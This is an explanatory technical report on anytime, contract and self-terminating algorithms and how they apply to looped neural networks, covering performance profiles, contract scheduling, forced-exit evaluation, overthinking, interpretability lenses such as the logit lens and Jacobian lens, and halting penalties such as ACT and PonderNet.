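# Anytime Algorithms versus Truncated Procedures in Learned Computation

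## What is an anytime algorithm?

An anytime algorithm is a procedure that returns a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and its answer tends to improve the longer it runs. For example, adding up the terms of a series for π gives a running total after each term, and later totals are closer to π than early ones. Many other procedures give nothing usable before they finish. A program that fills in a large table row by row and reads its answer from the last cell has no answer until it reaches that cell.

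Computer scientists named the distinction in the late 1980s with robots and medical advice systems in mind, which often have to act before a full calculation can finish. The distinction now also applies to neural networks. Some networks can run for a variable number of steps, and their developers can train them to stop early, for instance by penalizing each step. This training might produce a network that has a decent answer partway through, or one that finishes in fewer steps but has no useful answer until the last step. Engineers who cut a model's computation short to save money need to know which kind they have. So do AI safety researchers, some of whom argue that pressure for speed changes what kind of reasoning a model learns.

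### Where the idea came from

Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, while working on planning problems such as that of a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each object and react to it after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the time available varies, since several objects may arrive together or the belt may speed up, so a classifier that always needs four seconds will fail when the robot has only three.

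Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a controller could suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that would return some answer whenever they were stopped, and whose answers would improve with time in a well-behaved way. The first property was useful but ordinary. In their view, the combination of the other two distinguished the new class from traditional algorithms.

A *performance profile* plots that improvement as a curve of answer quality against computation time. Dean and Boddy classified decision procedures by the shape of this curve. Quality may rise linearly without limit, rise linearly to a ceiling, or rise quickly at first and then ever more slowly, which they called diminishing returns. They also described "one-shot improvement", where the value is zero before some threshold time τ and jumps to a fixed amount at τ. A one-shot curve never falls, so they correctly classified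 it as monotonic improvement, like the others. A profile that never falls is therefore weak evidence of anytime behaviour. It is more informative to check whether the answers available before the end of the curve are better than a guess made without any computation.

A one-shot procedure can be adequate when the time available hardly varies from case to case. Engineers can then tune it to the typical case and let the robot fall back on a default reaction when time is too short. Dean and Boddy thought such planning problems somewhat rare.

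A year earlier Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, had come to much the same idea from medical decision-making. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz complained that theorists studied almost nothing except the time an algorithm needs to run to termination, as if a result were either complete or worthless. A partly sorted file, for example, can still be useful. Horvitz wanted the value of an answer to increase continuously with the share of the required resources that the computation receives, and to converge on the value of the complete solution. Horvitz then subtracted a penalty for delay from the answer's value, much as developers now subtract a penalty per step, called a ponder cost, from the score on which they train a network.

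Horvitz also noted that a strategy with a continuous, rising curve is typically less efficient at reaching the complete solution than a strategy without one, because producing valuable partial results takes extra work. Someone who cares only about finished answers therefore has a reason to prefer the one-shot procedure.

Shlomo Zilberstein, who did much in the 1990s to turn the idea into an engineering method, listed seven desirable properties in a 1996 survey. The quality of an answer should be measurable, and the program should be able to recognise it at run time with little computation. Quality should not decrease with time, it should be consistent (similar for similar inputs and running times), and it should improve most at the start. The user should be able to interrupt the algorithm and get an answer, or suspend and resume it with little overhead. Recognisable quality is especially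 important because a program that can score its intermediate answers can keep the best one so far, so the quality of its output never falls. Without such a score, a program can replace a good answer with a worse one undetected.

*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) distinguishes three kinds of quality: certainty (how probable it is that the answer is right), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how much detail it contains). An algorithm may improve one of these without improving another. For example, if a diagnosis goes from "infection" to "bacterial infection" to the name of a bacterium, and is correct at each step, only its specificity has improved.

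### Contracts, self-termination and truncation

In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) divided anytime algorithms into interruptible and contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm does not need to know in advance when it will be stopped. A contract algorithm receives its time budget before it starts and may have no usable answer until that time is up. Both kinds give better answers when given more time, so Russell and Zilberstein counted both as anytime, as does much of the later literature. From here on, this report uses "anytime" only for interruptible algorithms.

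López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, illustrate the difference between interruptible and contract algorithms with an automated trading program and with dynamic programming. The trading program runs long simulations to price financial instruments. It needs an interruptible algorithm because, when a stock's bid price changes, it has to buy, sell or hold immediately, using whatever results the simulations have produced so far. Dynamic programming solves a problem by filling a table with solutions to smaller problems, and approximation methods built on it are typical contract algorithms. More time gives a closer approximation, but the program may need all of its time to fill the entries that matter, and a solution read from the table before then may be useless.

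Programmers use contract algorithms despite their rigidity because they are easier to build. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) note their simpler data structures and control in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, and López-Ortiz and colleagues add that strict guarantees are easier to prove for them. But if the deadline is extended, a contract algorithm may have no way to use the extra time.

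Many ordinary programs fit neither description. A *self-terminating procedure* receives no budget and stops when an internal test succeeds, as when a program tries divisors in turn until it finds a factor. Dean and Boddy mention Las Vegas algorithms, which always give a correct answer but whose running time depends on chance. They may have nothing to report until they finish. Bernstein and colleagues describe procedures that lie between a contract and self-termination. For example, a search with a depth limit has a known worst case but can finish much sooner, so a user who sets the limit does not control exactly how long the search runs.

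"Contract" and "self-terminating" describe how a procedure works, while a *truncated run* is an event that can happen to any procedure. Somebody stops the run before the procedure was designed or trained to finish. Zilberstein observed that programmers had traditionally interrupted programs to abort them, when nobody wanted the result any more, or to suspend them for something more urgent. Anytime algorithms added a new reason, that the result is already good enough. Problems arise when somebody stops a contract algorithm or a self-terminating procedure early and then uses the output as if it came from an anytime algorithm.

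### Majority and parity

A small example shows how much the shape of a profile depends on the problem rather than on the programmer's skill. The problem is to decide whether n fair coin tosses, recorded as ones and zeros, contain more ones than zeros, where n is large and odd. An algorithm reads the bits in order and keeps a tally. If it has to stop after a fraction f of the bits, its best guess is whichever value is ahead.

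How often is that guess right? Count each one as +1 and each zero as −1. The sum over the bits already read has variance fn, and the sum over all the bits has variance n. The covariance of the two sums is fn, because they share exactly the bits already read. Their correlation is therefore fn divided by √(fn × n), which is √f. For large n the sums behave like a pair of normally distributed variables with that correlation. An old result, Sheppard's formula, gives the probability that two such variables have opposite signs. As O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, states it, the probability is arccos(ρ)/π for correlation ρ. The guess is right when the signs agree, so its chance of success is

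1 − arccos(√f)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π.

The guess is correct 53% of the time after 1% of the bits, 67% after a quarter, 75% after half, and 83% after three quarters. The simplest algorithm for majority voting is therefore a respectable anytime algorithm. Its returns diminish only at first, as the four quarters of the input add about 17, 8, 8 and 17 percentage points. The last quarter adds as much as the first because many close votes stay undecided until nearly every bit is in.

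Mossel (2009), in *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions*, derived the same limit for a pollster who predicts an election from a random sample of the voters. Mossel also proved that if a yes-or-no rule is balanced and no single vote has much influence on the outcome, nobody can predict its result from a given share of the votes noticeably better than they could predict a large majority vote from the same share.

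Reading only some of the same bits doesn't help in guessing their *parity*, which is whether the number of ones is odd. Even when only one bit is unread, it is equally likely to be a one or a zero, and the answer depends on which it is. A guess is therefore right 50% of the time after a quarter of the bits, after half, and after 999 out of 1,000, and the answer becomes certain only with the last bit. Mossel's *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives the general result that fixing fewer than all n bits leaves the expected parity unchanged, although each bit has the greatest possible influence on the outcome.

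Some problems, such as parity, allow no useful partial answer whatever the algorithm, because the bits read so far contain no information about the final answer. If a network answers parity questions at chance until its final step, this is due to the problem itself, so we can't infer from it how the network generally computes.

The parity program makes progress before it finishes. After 999 bits it holds the parity of those bits and needs only one more step. Someone who resumes the run can use almost all of the work already done, but stopping there gives no useful answer. A performance profile measures only the answer, so it doesn't show this stored progress.

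A program's profile also depends on the input distribution. Suppose that only one bit in a hundred is a one. With ten bits still unread, the number of ones among them is even with probability (1 + 0.98¹⁰)/2, about 91%, so the parity of the bits already read is the right answer 91% of the time. With a hundred bits unread, the figure is 57%. The program is the same, but its accuracy now rises gradually near the end instead of jumping at the last bit. Any claim that a procedure is anytime therefore has to specify the inputs.

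Averaging over runs can also make one-shot improvement look gradual. Mossel compares majority with a "dictator" rule, under which one voter decides everything. If the votes arrive in random order, the deciding vote is among the first fraction f of them with probability f, and until it arrives the prediction is a coin toss. On average the prediction is right with probability (1 + f)/2, which gives 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% when a quarter, half and three quarters of the votes have arrived. This average improvement looks at least as gradual as majority's. In each run, however, the probability of being right jumps from 50% to 100% when the deciding vote arrives, at a time that varies between runs.

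### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

A contract algorithm may be useless when cut short, but Russell and Zilberstein found a simple way to build an interruptible algorithm from it. The new algorithm runs the contract algorithm with a budget of 1 unit of time, then restarts it with budgets of 2, 4, 8, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the most recent finished run.

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract finishes, since the time has gone and the answer has not arrived.

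| Contract length | Runs from | Runs until | Longest contract finished just before the end | Elapsed time ÷ finished contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 15 | 31 | 8 | 3.88 |
| 32 | 31 | 63 | 16 | 3.94 |

If the algorithm is interrupted just before time 31, the contract of length 16 is unfinished, so the algorithm returns the answer from the contract of length 8. In general, once the contract of length 2ᵏ has finished, the next one finishes at time 2ᵏ⁺² − 1. Any interruption before then comes before time 4 · 2ᵏ, so the last finished contract is at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time. The *acceleration ratio* is the worst-case ratio of the elapsed time to the length of the last finished contract, which is 4 for the doubling schedule. A machine four times as fast, running this schedule, would do at least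 as well as a contract algorithm whose user knew the deadline in advance.

If each contract is b times as long as the one before, the quotient in the last column tends to b²/(b − 1). This is smallest when the length doubles each time, which gives 4, while growth by a factor of 1.5 or 3 gives 4.5. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no schedule of any kind can do better than 4 on a single processor.

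The argument that Bernstein and colleagues give is short enough to sketch for one processor. Let H(k) be the total length of the first k contracts, and suppose the schedule guarantees a ratio r. Just before contract k + 2 finishes, the elapsed time is H(k + 2) and the longest finished contract has length H(k + 1) − H(k), so H(k + 2) is at most r times that length. Let c be the factor by which the total grows with each new contract. If c ever stays the same or increases from one contract to the next, the inequality implies that r is at least c²/(c − 1). If c always decreases, it approaches a limit, and the same bound holds with c equal to that limit. Since (c − 2)² is never negative, c²/(c − 1) is at least 4, and so r is too.

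The bound assumes that the interruption may come at any moment without warning. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) studies how a forecast of the interruption can improve the ratio. A correct forecast lowers it to 2, because all the contract lengths can be scaled by a common factor so that a long contract finishes at the forecast time, as the contract of length 16 does at time 31 in the table. The schedule still guarantees a ratio of four if the forecast is wrong, but if the interruption comes a moment before the forecast time, the long contract is unfinished and the ratio is back near 4. When the forecast is a probability distribution over stopping times, schedules that keep the guarantee of four can always bring the ratio, measured in expectation, to about 2.77. Running contracts on parallel processors also lowers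 the ratio. By Bernstein and colleagues' formula, it is about 2.6 with two processors and approaches 1 as more are added.

Horvitz had said that producing useful partial results takes extra work, without saying how much. With the doubling schedule, reaching a given quality takes at most four times as long as it would with the contract algorithm alone. How much quality this delay loses depends on the algorithm's profile, and the loss is small if quality levels off early. For a one-shot procedure with threshold τ, the schedule only delays the jump in quality, to 4τ at the latest, and the user still has nothing before the jump. It doesn't help with parity either, because short contracts return random guesses. The schedule removes the need to know the time budget in advance, but it provides useful partial results only if the procedure already gives useful answers on shorter budgets.

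### States, readouts and inner search

Dean and Boddy listed the study of functions applied repeatedly to a finite set as one place to look for anytime algorithms. They noted its close ties to "connectionist models", as neural networks were usually called at the time. The networks that best fit the classical description of an anytime algorithm today also apply the same function repeatedly.

A *looped network* applies the same block of layers repeatedly to an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Write x for the input and h(t) for the state after t steps. One step computes

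h(t + 1) = F(h(t), x),

with the same trained function F every time. A second trained function, the *readout* G, turns a state into an answer, y(t) = G(h(t)), usually in the form of a probability for each possible answer. Most language models use a transformer with a fixed stack of layers, each with weights of its own. Researchers can attach a readout to an intermediate layer of such a stack as well, and then the layers play the part of steps.

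A looped network also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is to run a fixed number of steps. Another is to stop once the state or the answer barely changes from one step to the next. Developers can also train the network to output a probability of stopping at each step. Alternatively, a user or a server may stop the network if it takes too long.

The classical terms apply to learned networks if used with care. A network trained only with sixteen steps resembles a contract algorithm whose budget is fixed in its weights. A network with a learned stopping rule is self-terminating. Either network is also anytime if G(h(t)) is a usable answer at steps other than the end point set by the training schedule or the stopping rule. The equations alone don't determine which terms fit. An F that keeps a running tally in the state makes the readout follow the majority curve, but a slightly different F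 can keep a running parity instead, which makes every early readout no better than chance.

A network trivially meets the classical definition's requirement of "some answer" at every moment, because its readout turns any state it receives into a well-formed set of probabilities, at step 2 as readily as at step 16. In Dean and Boddy's planner, by contrast, a procedure that takes a fixed time to reach its answer outputs a null reaction until that time is up, and anyone can see that it is null. Whether a network is an anytime algorithm therefore depends on whether its early answers are any good, which can't be judged from their form.

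An early state might contain enough information to answer the question, but in a form that the readout G cannot translate, especially if training has only applied G to final states. A poor early answer can therefore mean either that the computation has not got far or that G cannot translate what the computation has produced. Tallies and parities avoid this problem because their programmers choose the format of the state, which nobody does in a trained network.

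The case of most interest for AI safety is a network that performs an *inner search*, a process inside a trained model that generates candidate actions or answers and selects among them by some criterion. A chess network does this if its state represents several possible moves, works out where each would lead, and passes the most promising one to the readout. A network that maps positions to moves by learned association, with no alternatives represented at any step, has no inner search. The two networks can choose the same move in every position anyone has tried, so telling them apart takes evidence about what happens between input and output.

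Whether an interrupted inner search leaves a usable answer depends on whether it has a best candidate so far and whether the readout can express it. A search that scores complete plans one after another has a best plan so far as soon as it has scored the first, but a search that builds a single plan backwards from its goal may have no first move until it is almost done.

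## How can one tell whether a trained network is anytime?

The most direct test is to stop the network after each step and score the answer it gives there. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) calls this a *forced exit*. The test ignores any stopping rule the network has learned and scores every test question at every step, which gives the network's performance profile. The paper treats this profile separately from the stopping rule because the network's early answers may be poor, or they may be good while the rule picks the wrong step.

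Much of the recent evidence comes from two looped language models. Ouro, in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, applies its whole stack of layers four times for each token (a word or piece of a word). Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has a core of four layers that users can repeat as many times as they like. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Huginn scores 58.5% after 8 repetitions, 64.7% after 16 and 65.2% after 32. Guessing would score 25%, so stopping after 8 repetitions still gives most of the improvement over chance.

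The same model gives quite different results on another task. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn school mathematics problems and made it answer without writing out its reasoning. It solved 3.1% of them after 4 steps and 4.9% after 32, so there was little progress to interrupt. Ouro's accuracy can also rise steeply with more loops. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports that the 1.4-billion-parameter model goes from 45% after one loop to 82% after four on one set of two-step questions.

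A forced-exit curve also needs a baseline. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2025) adapts an object-detection network so that users can interrupt it. Its definition of an anytime model requires a valid output at every moment, expected quality that never falls, and an output that eventually settles. By this definition, every model has what the paper calls a "trivial anytime version", which returns a default answer until the real one is ready. To tell this version from a useful one, the paper averages quality over the whole running time. One detector's finished answers score 67.3 points and its average is 47.1, about 70% of what it would get if the final quality were available from the start. A detector that reported no objects until it finished would average close to zero.

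### Improvement on average and on each input

Kuhse and colleagues require only that quality rise on average over inputs. The average can rise even when some answers get worse, as in this invented example with five questions and four steps.

| Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Right at some step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | right | yes |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | yes |
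| C | wrong | wrong | right | right | yes |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | right | yes |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | yes |
| **Accuracy** | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** | **100%** |

Accuracy rises by 20 points at every step, yet the network later gets wrong the only question it answered correctly at the start. Between steps 2 and 3, two answers change from wrong to right and one changes from right to wrong, but the average shows only the net gain.

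Question B is a case of *overthinking*, in which extra steps turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) use the word more broadly, for any input on which a network reaches the right answer before its last layer. They distinguish a wasteful effect, where the remaining layers only add computation, from a destructive effect, where the final answer is wrong. From here on, "overthinking" means the destructive effect.

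The last column of the table gives the *oracle accuracy*, the share of inputs for which at least one step has the right answer. Le and colleagues explain that a large gap between oracle accuracy and actual accuracy means that a better choice of step would help, while a low oracle accuracy means that often no step has the right answer. No real system can reach the oracle accuracy, since it would have to know the answers already. Random changes of answer between steps also inflate oracle accuracy. If a network guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, independently at each of four steps, its oracle accuracy is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

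*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec et al., 2023) examines whether networks built to be stopped early lose correct answers when they run longer. These early-exit networks have readouts at several depths, and the training loss includes all of them. In one such network, MSDNet, average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, rose at every exit. But on about 30% of the pictures, the network gave the right class at one exit and a wrong one at a later exit. For about a quarter of the pictures, the probability of the true class fell by at least 50 percentage points at some point. On one picture, that probability was around 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, around 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

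The majority vote from the previous section suggests that a network can lose some right answers and still be anytime. By the same normal approximation, as the count goes from a quarter of the votes to half, the tally turns from right to wrong in 1/12 of races and from wrong to right in 1/6. The tally loses those right answers even though no other method of guessing from the same votes does better. An image network, unlike the tally, has its whole input from the beginning, so missing input can't explain its losses. Even so, the number of right answers it loses is most informative when compared with the number of wrong answers it corrects.

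In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) had eight looped models predict each next token in the text of mathematics problems, and recorded their predictions after every step. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% over 16 steps, with nearly all of the gain by step 10 and no decline afterwards. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro-Thinking, a version of Ouro that its developers tuned for written reasoning, was less accurate after its last step than after its first, because the later steps broke a right first prediction for 9.1% of tokens and fixed a wrong one for 7.0%. Across the eight models, 3–11% of tokens had a right prediction at some step and a wrong one at the last. These figures measure how well the models predict text, and accuracy at solving the problems might change differently from step to step.

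Overthinking can be much more abrupt when a network runs past the depth it was trained for. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a table of rules through 32 input symbols and give the final result at loop 32. The models resembled contract algorithms that lose their answer soon after the contract ends. They were always right at loop 32, but only 61% of the time one loop later and 22% at loop 64.

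### A correction and its limits

To avoid losing good answers, Zilberstein proposed keeping the best one so far, which requires a way to score answers during the run. Jazbec and colleagues tried this with the network's own confidence as the score. They also proposed a correction, called a *product of experts*, that combines the outputs of all the exits reached so far.

In its strict form, every exit votes yes or no on every class. A class remains only if every exit so far has voted for it, and the remaining classes share the probability equally. If eight classes remain after the first exit and four after the second, the probability of each of those four rises from 1/8 to 1/4. Classes that drop out never come back, so the number of remaining classes never grows, and the probability of a class that lasts to the end never falls.

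That guarantee doesn't cover a true class that some exit votes against, since its probability drops to zero and stays there. The strict form also gives poor answers, because the network has to pick at random among the remaining classes. The practical version replaces each vote with the exit's numerical score for the class, sets negative scores to zero, and multiplies the scores from all exits so far, giving later exits more weight. This restores most of the accuracy but loses the guarantee. Suppose the first exit scores two classes 3 and 1, and the second scores them 1 and 2. With equal weights, the products are 3 and 2, so the first class's probability falls from 75% to 60%.

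On CIFAR-100, the network's answer went from right to wrong on about 30% of pictures before the correction and about 13% after it, without any retraining. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correction reduced this share from 15.1% to 6.5%. With the correction, the true class never lost more than 0.01 of probability on any ImageNet test picture, but the answer could still become wrong because another class can gain more probability. For example, if the true class goes from 40% to 45% while another goes from 35% to 55%, the answer becomes wrong even though the true class has become more probable.

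Some of the improvement comes from the network giving fewer right answers early on, so it has fewer to lose. Its oracle accuracy, the share of CIFAR-100 pictures it got right at one or more exits, fell from 87.4% to 83.6%. Keeping the most confident answer reduced the loss of right answers further, to about 9%, but lowered oracle accuracy to 81.4%. The product method also makes the network underconfident at early exits, and it helps less when there are few classes. Jazbec and colleagues recommend keeping the most confident answer instead when there are fewer than five classes.

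### Hard and soft interruption

A forced-exit curve leaves out the time a real system needs for the readout, which turns its state into an answer. Kuhse and colleagues distinguish two cases. In *soft* interruption, the system runs the readout during a grace period after the stop signal. In *hard* interruption there is no grace period, so the system has to prepare an answer after every step in case the signal comes, and it discards most of these answers.

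The extra computation needed for hard interruption depends on the size of the readout. Huginn passes its state through two closing layers before the output layer, so preparing an answer after every pass through its four-layer core would add two layers to every four. Ouro's readout is only an output layer, which is small compared with the 48 layers of each loop in the larger model. Kuhse and colleagues found that with many exits, the readouts can take more computation than the rest of their detector. They measured their curves under soft interruption and left out the computation for exits that the system didn't use.

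Hardware also limits how often a system can stop. A graphics processor runs operations from a queue, and the program can't easily cancel operations already in it. Developers can split the network into chunks and check for a stop signal between them, but this slows down uninterrupted runs. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds without early exits, and with fifteen exit points the longest wait between possible answers is still about 2 milliseconds.

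### When the readout cannot read the state

Researchers have several tools for checking whether a state holds an answer that the readout can't translate. The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer, which scores every token, directly to an intermediate state. The *tuned lens* first passes the state through a translation trained for the purpose. The *Jacobian lens* also translates the state first, but derives the translation from the network's own computation.

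These tools can disagree about the same state. Lu and colleagues gave Huginn simple arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and decoded the state after each of the core's four layers, once with the logit lens and once with Huginn's closing layers. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits, while the closing layers produced words such as "clarification". After the fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the closing layers produced digits. Each of Huginn's steps ends after the fourth layer, and its own readout includes the closing layers, so an interrupted Huginn would have digits available that the logit lens alone would miss.

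Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, extended the Jacobian lens from ordinary transformers to Ouro and Huginn. The lens measures how a small change to each number in an earlier state would change each number in a chosen later state, the target. Averaged over many passages of text (Wang and Reid used 1,000), these sensitivities form a matrix,

J = E[∂h(target)/∂h(source)].

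Multiplying the earlier state by J estimates its contribution to the target, and the output layer turns this estimate into tokens.

Wang and Reid first used the plain logit lens to see how readable the states are at each depth. In the larger Ouro model, the lens's top token matched the model's output token 64–71% of the time at the ends of loops, but only 1–7% of the time in the middle of a loop. Ouro's training had scored the output at the end of every loop, and its states were readable there and almost nowhere else. Huginn's states were weakly readable throughout the repeated core, where the tokens matched 15–25% of the time, and the match rose to 63% after the closing layers.

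Huginn's figures understate what it could return if someone stopped it, because a logit lens applied to the core skips the closing layers. Olszowiec and colleagues used each model's full readout and found that Huginn was right on 45% of tokens after one step. The two experiments use different texts and targets, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit what Lu and colleagues saw with the sums.

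The Jacobian lens gave a misleading result at first. When Wang and Reid aimed it at Ouro's final state, it showed only punctuation during the first three loops. They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop, and gave Ouro the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle of the first loop, this lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second loop it showed "Italy", which the prompt doesn't contain, and "Italy" remained through loops three and four.

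The lens aimed at the final state had missed this because Ouro converts its conclusions into a form close to output tokens at the end of each loop, and the next loop converts them back into its internal form. This second conversion is not linear, so its effect differs from prompt to prompt, and a single average matrix can't track "Italy" through it. In Huginn, which has no such conversion between steps, each lens works only for the last one or two steps before its target. By aiming lenses at many different steps, Wang and Reid could follow an answer such as "Tokyo" from the second or third step to the sixteenth.

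### Present, findable or returned

These results involve three claims about an interrupted network. The weakest is that the answer is *present* in its state. Even a state that only copies the question satisfies this claim, because a powerful enough decoder could work out the answer from the copy.

A stronger claim is that a *probe can find it*. This depends on the probe as well as the network, since a powerful probe may do part of the computation itself. The probe may also find only an intermediate result, such as "Italy" for a question about currency. In another of Wang and Reid's tests, which asked Huginn to name the author of a passage, the Jacobian lens's top five tokens always included the passage's language, but Huginn answered none of the eight questions correctly. A probe can also miss content that is present. The Jacobian lens measures influence on the model's next output, so it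 can't detect content that affects only later outputs.

A system is interruptible only if it *would return the answer if stopped*. Testing this requires using the system's own readout and, strictly, actually stopping the run. Most studies read the early answers while the run continues. Olszowiec and colleagues did so, and they warn that if a language model stopped early on each token, the rougher tokens it produced might make later ones worse. Le and colleagues note that the published Ouro program can return the answer from an earlier loop but still runs all the remaining loops, so it saves no computation.

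In Zhou and colleagues' models, the right result for the kth symbol first appears at loop k. One version, trained to keep its results available, still had 99.8% of its final results right at loop 64. When the researchers copied out each result as soon as it appeared but let the states keep changing, all the results were correct. When they instead froze each symbol's state at that moment, as a program does when it stops work on finished tokens, accuracy on the final result fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing two loops later brought it back to 99.8%. A maze-solving network behaved similarly. It solved none of 32 mazes when the researchers froze each pixel as its answer arrived, 28 when they waited two more steps, and all 32 when they waited four. Later parts of the computation evidently depend on updates that a state receives after its own answer is readable, so an engineer who wants to stop work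 on some tokens early has to test the system with those tokens stopped.

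## What do halting penalties reward before the last step?

A looped network has a good answer at step 2 of 4 only if training rewards a good answer at that step, or if training for good late answers also produces good early ones. Developers who want a network to stop early usually train it with a *halting penalty*, a term in the training objective that depends on when the network stops. Some halting penalties reward good early answers and others don't, depending mainly on how widely they spread the stopping times on each input.

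### The objectives

These networks have an *exit gate*, a small extra output that computes a number between 0 and 1 from the state after each step. These numbers determine the exit distribution, in which p(t) is the probability of stopping at step t. As before, y(t) is the answer after step t. Its loss is ℓ(t), and T is the maximum number of steps. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so a loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61% and a loss of 2 to 14%.

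Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a design known as ACT. Write a(n) for the gate's output after step n. The network stops at the first step N where the running total of these outputs reaches 0.99. Each earlier step has the weight p(n) = a(n), and step N has the remainder, R = 1 − a(1) − … − a(N − 1). The network averages its answers with these weights,

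ȳ = p(1)y(1) + … + p(N)y(N),

and averages its states in the same way. Training minimises

L(ȳ) + τ(N + R),

where L(ȳ) is the loss of the averaged answer, N + R is the *ponder cost*, and τ is the price of computation.

Suppose the gate's outputs are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops at step 3 with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and a ponder cost of 3.2. If training raises the second output to 0.7, the total reaches 1 at step 2 and the cost drops to 2.7. The gradient doesn't reflect such jumps in the step count N. Graves therefore treats N as a constant and lets training reduce the remainder R, which pushes up the gate's outputs before the last step until N drops. The ponder cost doesn't depend on how good the answers are.

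In PonderNet, by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, the gate's output λ(t) is the probability of stopping at step t if the network has not stopped already. The exit distribution is then

p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t − 1)),

and the last allowed step can take whatever probability remains. Training minimises

p(1)ℓ(1) + … + p(T)ℓ(T) + β KL(p ‖ π).

The final term is a penalty equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ π), which measures how far the exit distribution p is from a *prior* π, a distribution over steps that the developers fix in advance. The divergence is the sum of p(t) ln[p(t)/π(t)] over all steps, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. PonderNet's prior is geometric, so each step's probability is 1 − g times that of the step before. Without a cap on steps, its average is 1/g. Banino and colleagues wanted the prior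 to pull the network towards that average and to keep some probability on every step, so that training explores different stopping times.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the paper that introduced Ouro, use the same kind of gate and minimise

p(1)ℓ(1) + … + p(T)ℓ(T) − β H(p).

Here H(p), the *entropy* of the exit distribution, is minus the sum of p(t) ln p(t). It is zero when the network always stops at the same step and largest, at ln T, when all steps are equally likely. Since the divergence from a uniform prior is ln T − H(p), this objective is the same as PonderNet's with a uniform prior, apart from a constant. Zhu and colleagues chose that prior so that the penalty would favour neither short nor long runs.

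### How much training each step gets

PonderNet and Ouro's gate share the sum of p(t)ℓ(t) over steps. If θ is one of the network's weights, a small change in θ changes this sum at the rate

Σ p(t) ∂ℓ(t)/∂θ + Σ ℓ(t) ∂p(t)/∂θ.

The gradient term with ∂ℓ(t)/∂θ improves the answer at each step t, weighted by p(t). The term with ∂p(t)/∂θ shifts exit probability towards steps that already have low losses, without improving the answers themselves. The answer at a step where the network almost never stops therefore gets almost no direct training.

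Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, show that the average update is the same weighted sum when training picks one stopping step at random for each example and scores only the answer at that step. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, saw the consequence of this weighting in a three-loop language model whose gate stopped using the middle exit. The loss at that exit rose to about 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right token.

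### A time cost selects a single step

Suppose the losses after four steps are 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and treat them as fixed for now. With a time cost of τ per step, the objective is

Σ p(t)[ℓ(t) + τt].

This is a weighted average of the numbers in brackets, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The best exit distribution therefore puts all its probability on the step where ℓ(t) + τt is smallest.

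| Time cost τ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Best stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.5** | step 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | **1.2** | 1.3 | step 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | **2.0** | 2.1 | 2.5 | step 2 |

When returns diminish, as they do here, the best policy is to take another step whenever it will lower the loss by more than τ. At τ = 0.2, step 3 is worth taking because it lowers the loss by 0.4, but step 4 is not, since it lowers the loss by only 0.1.

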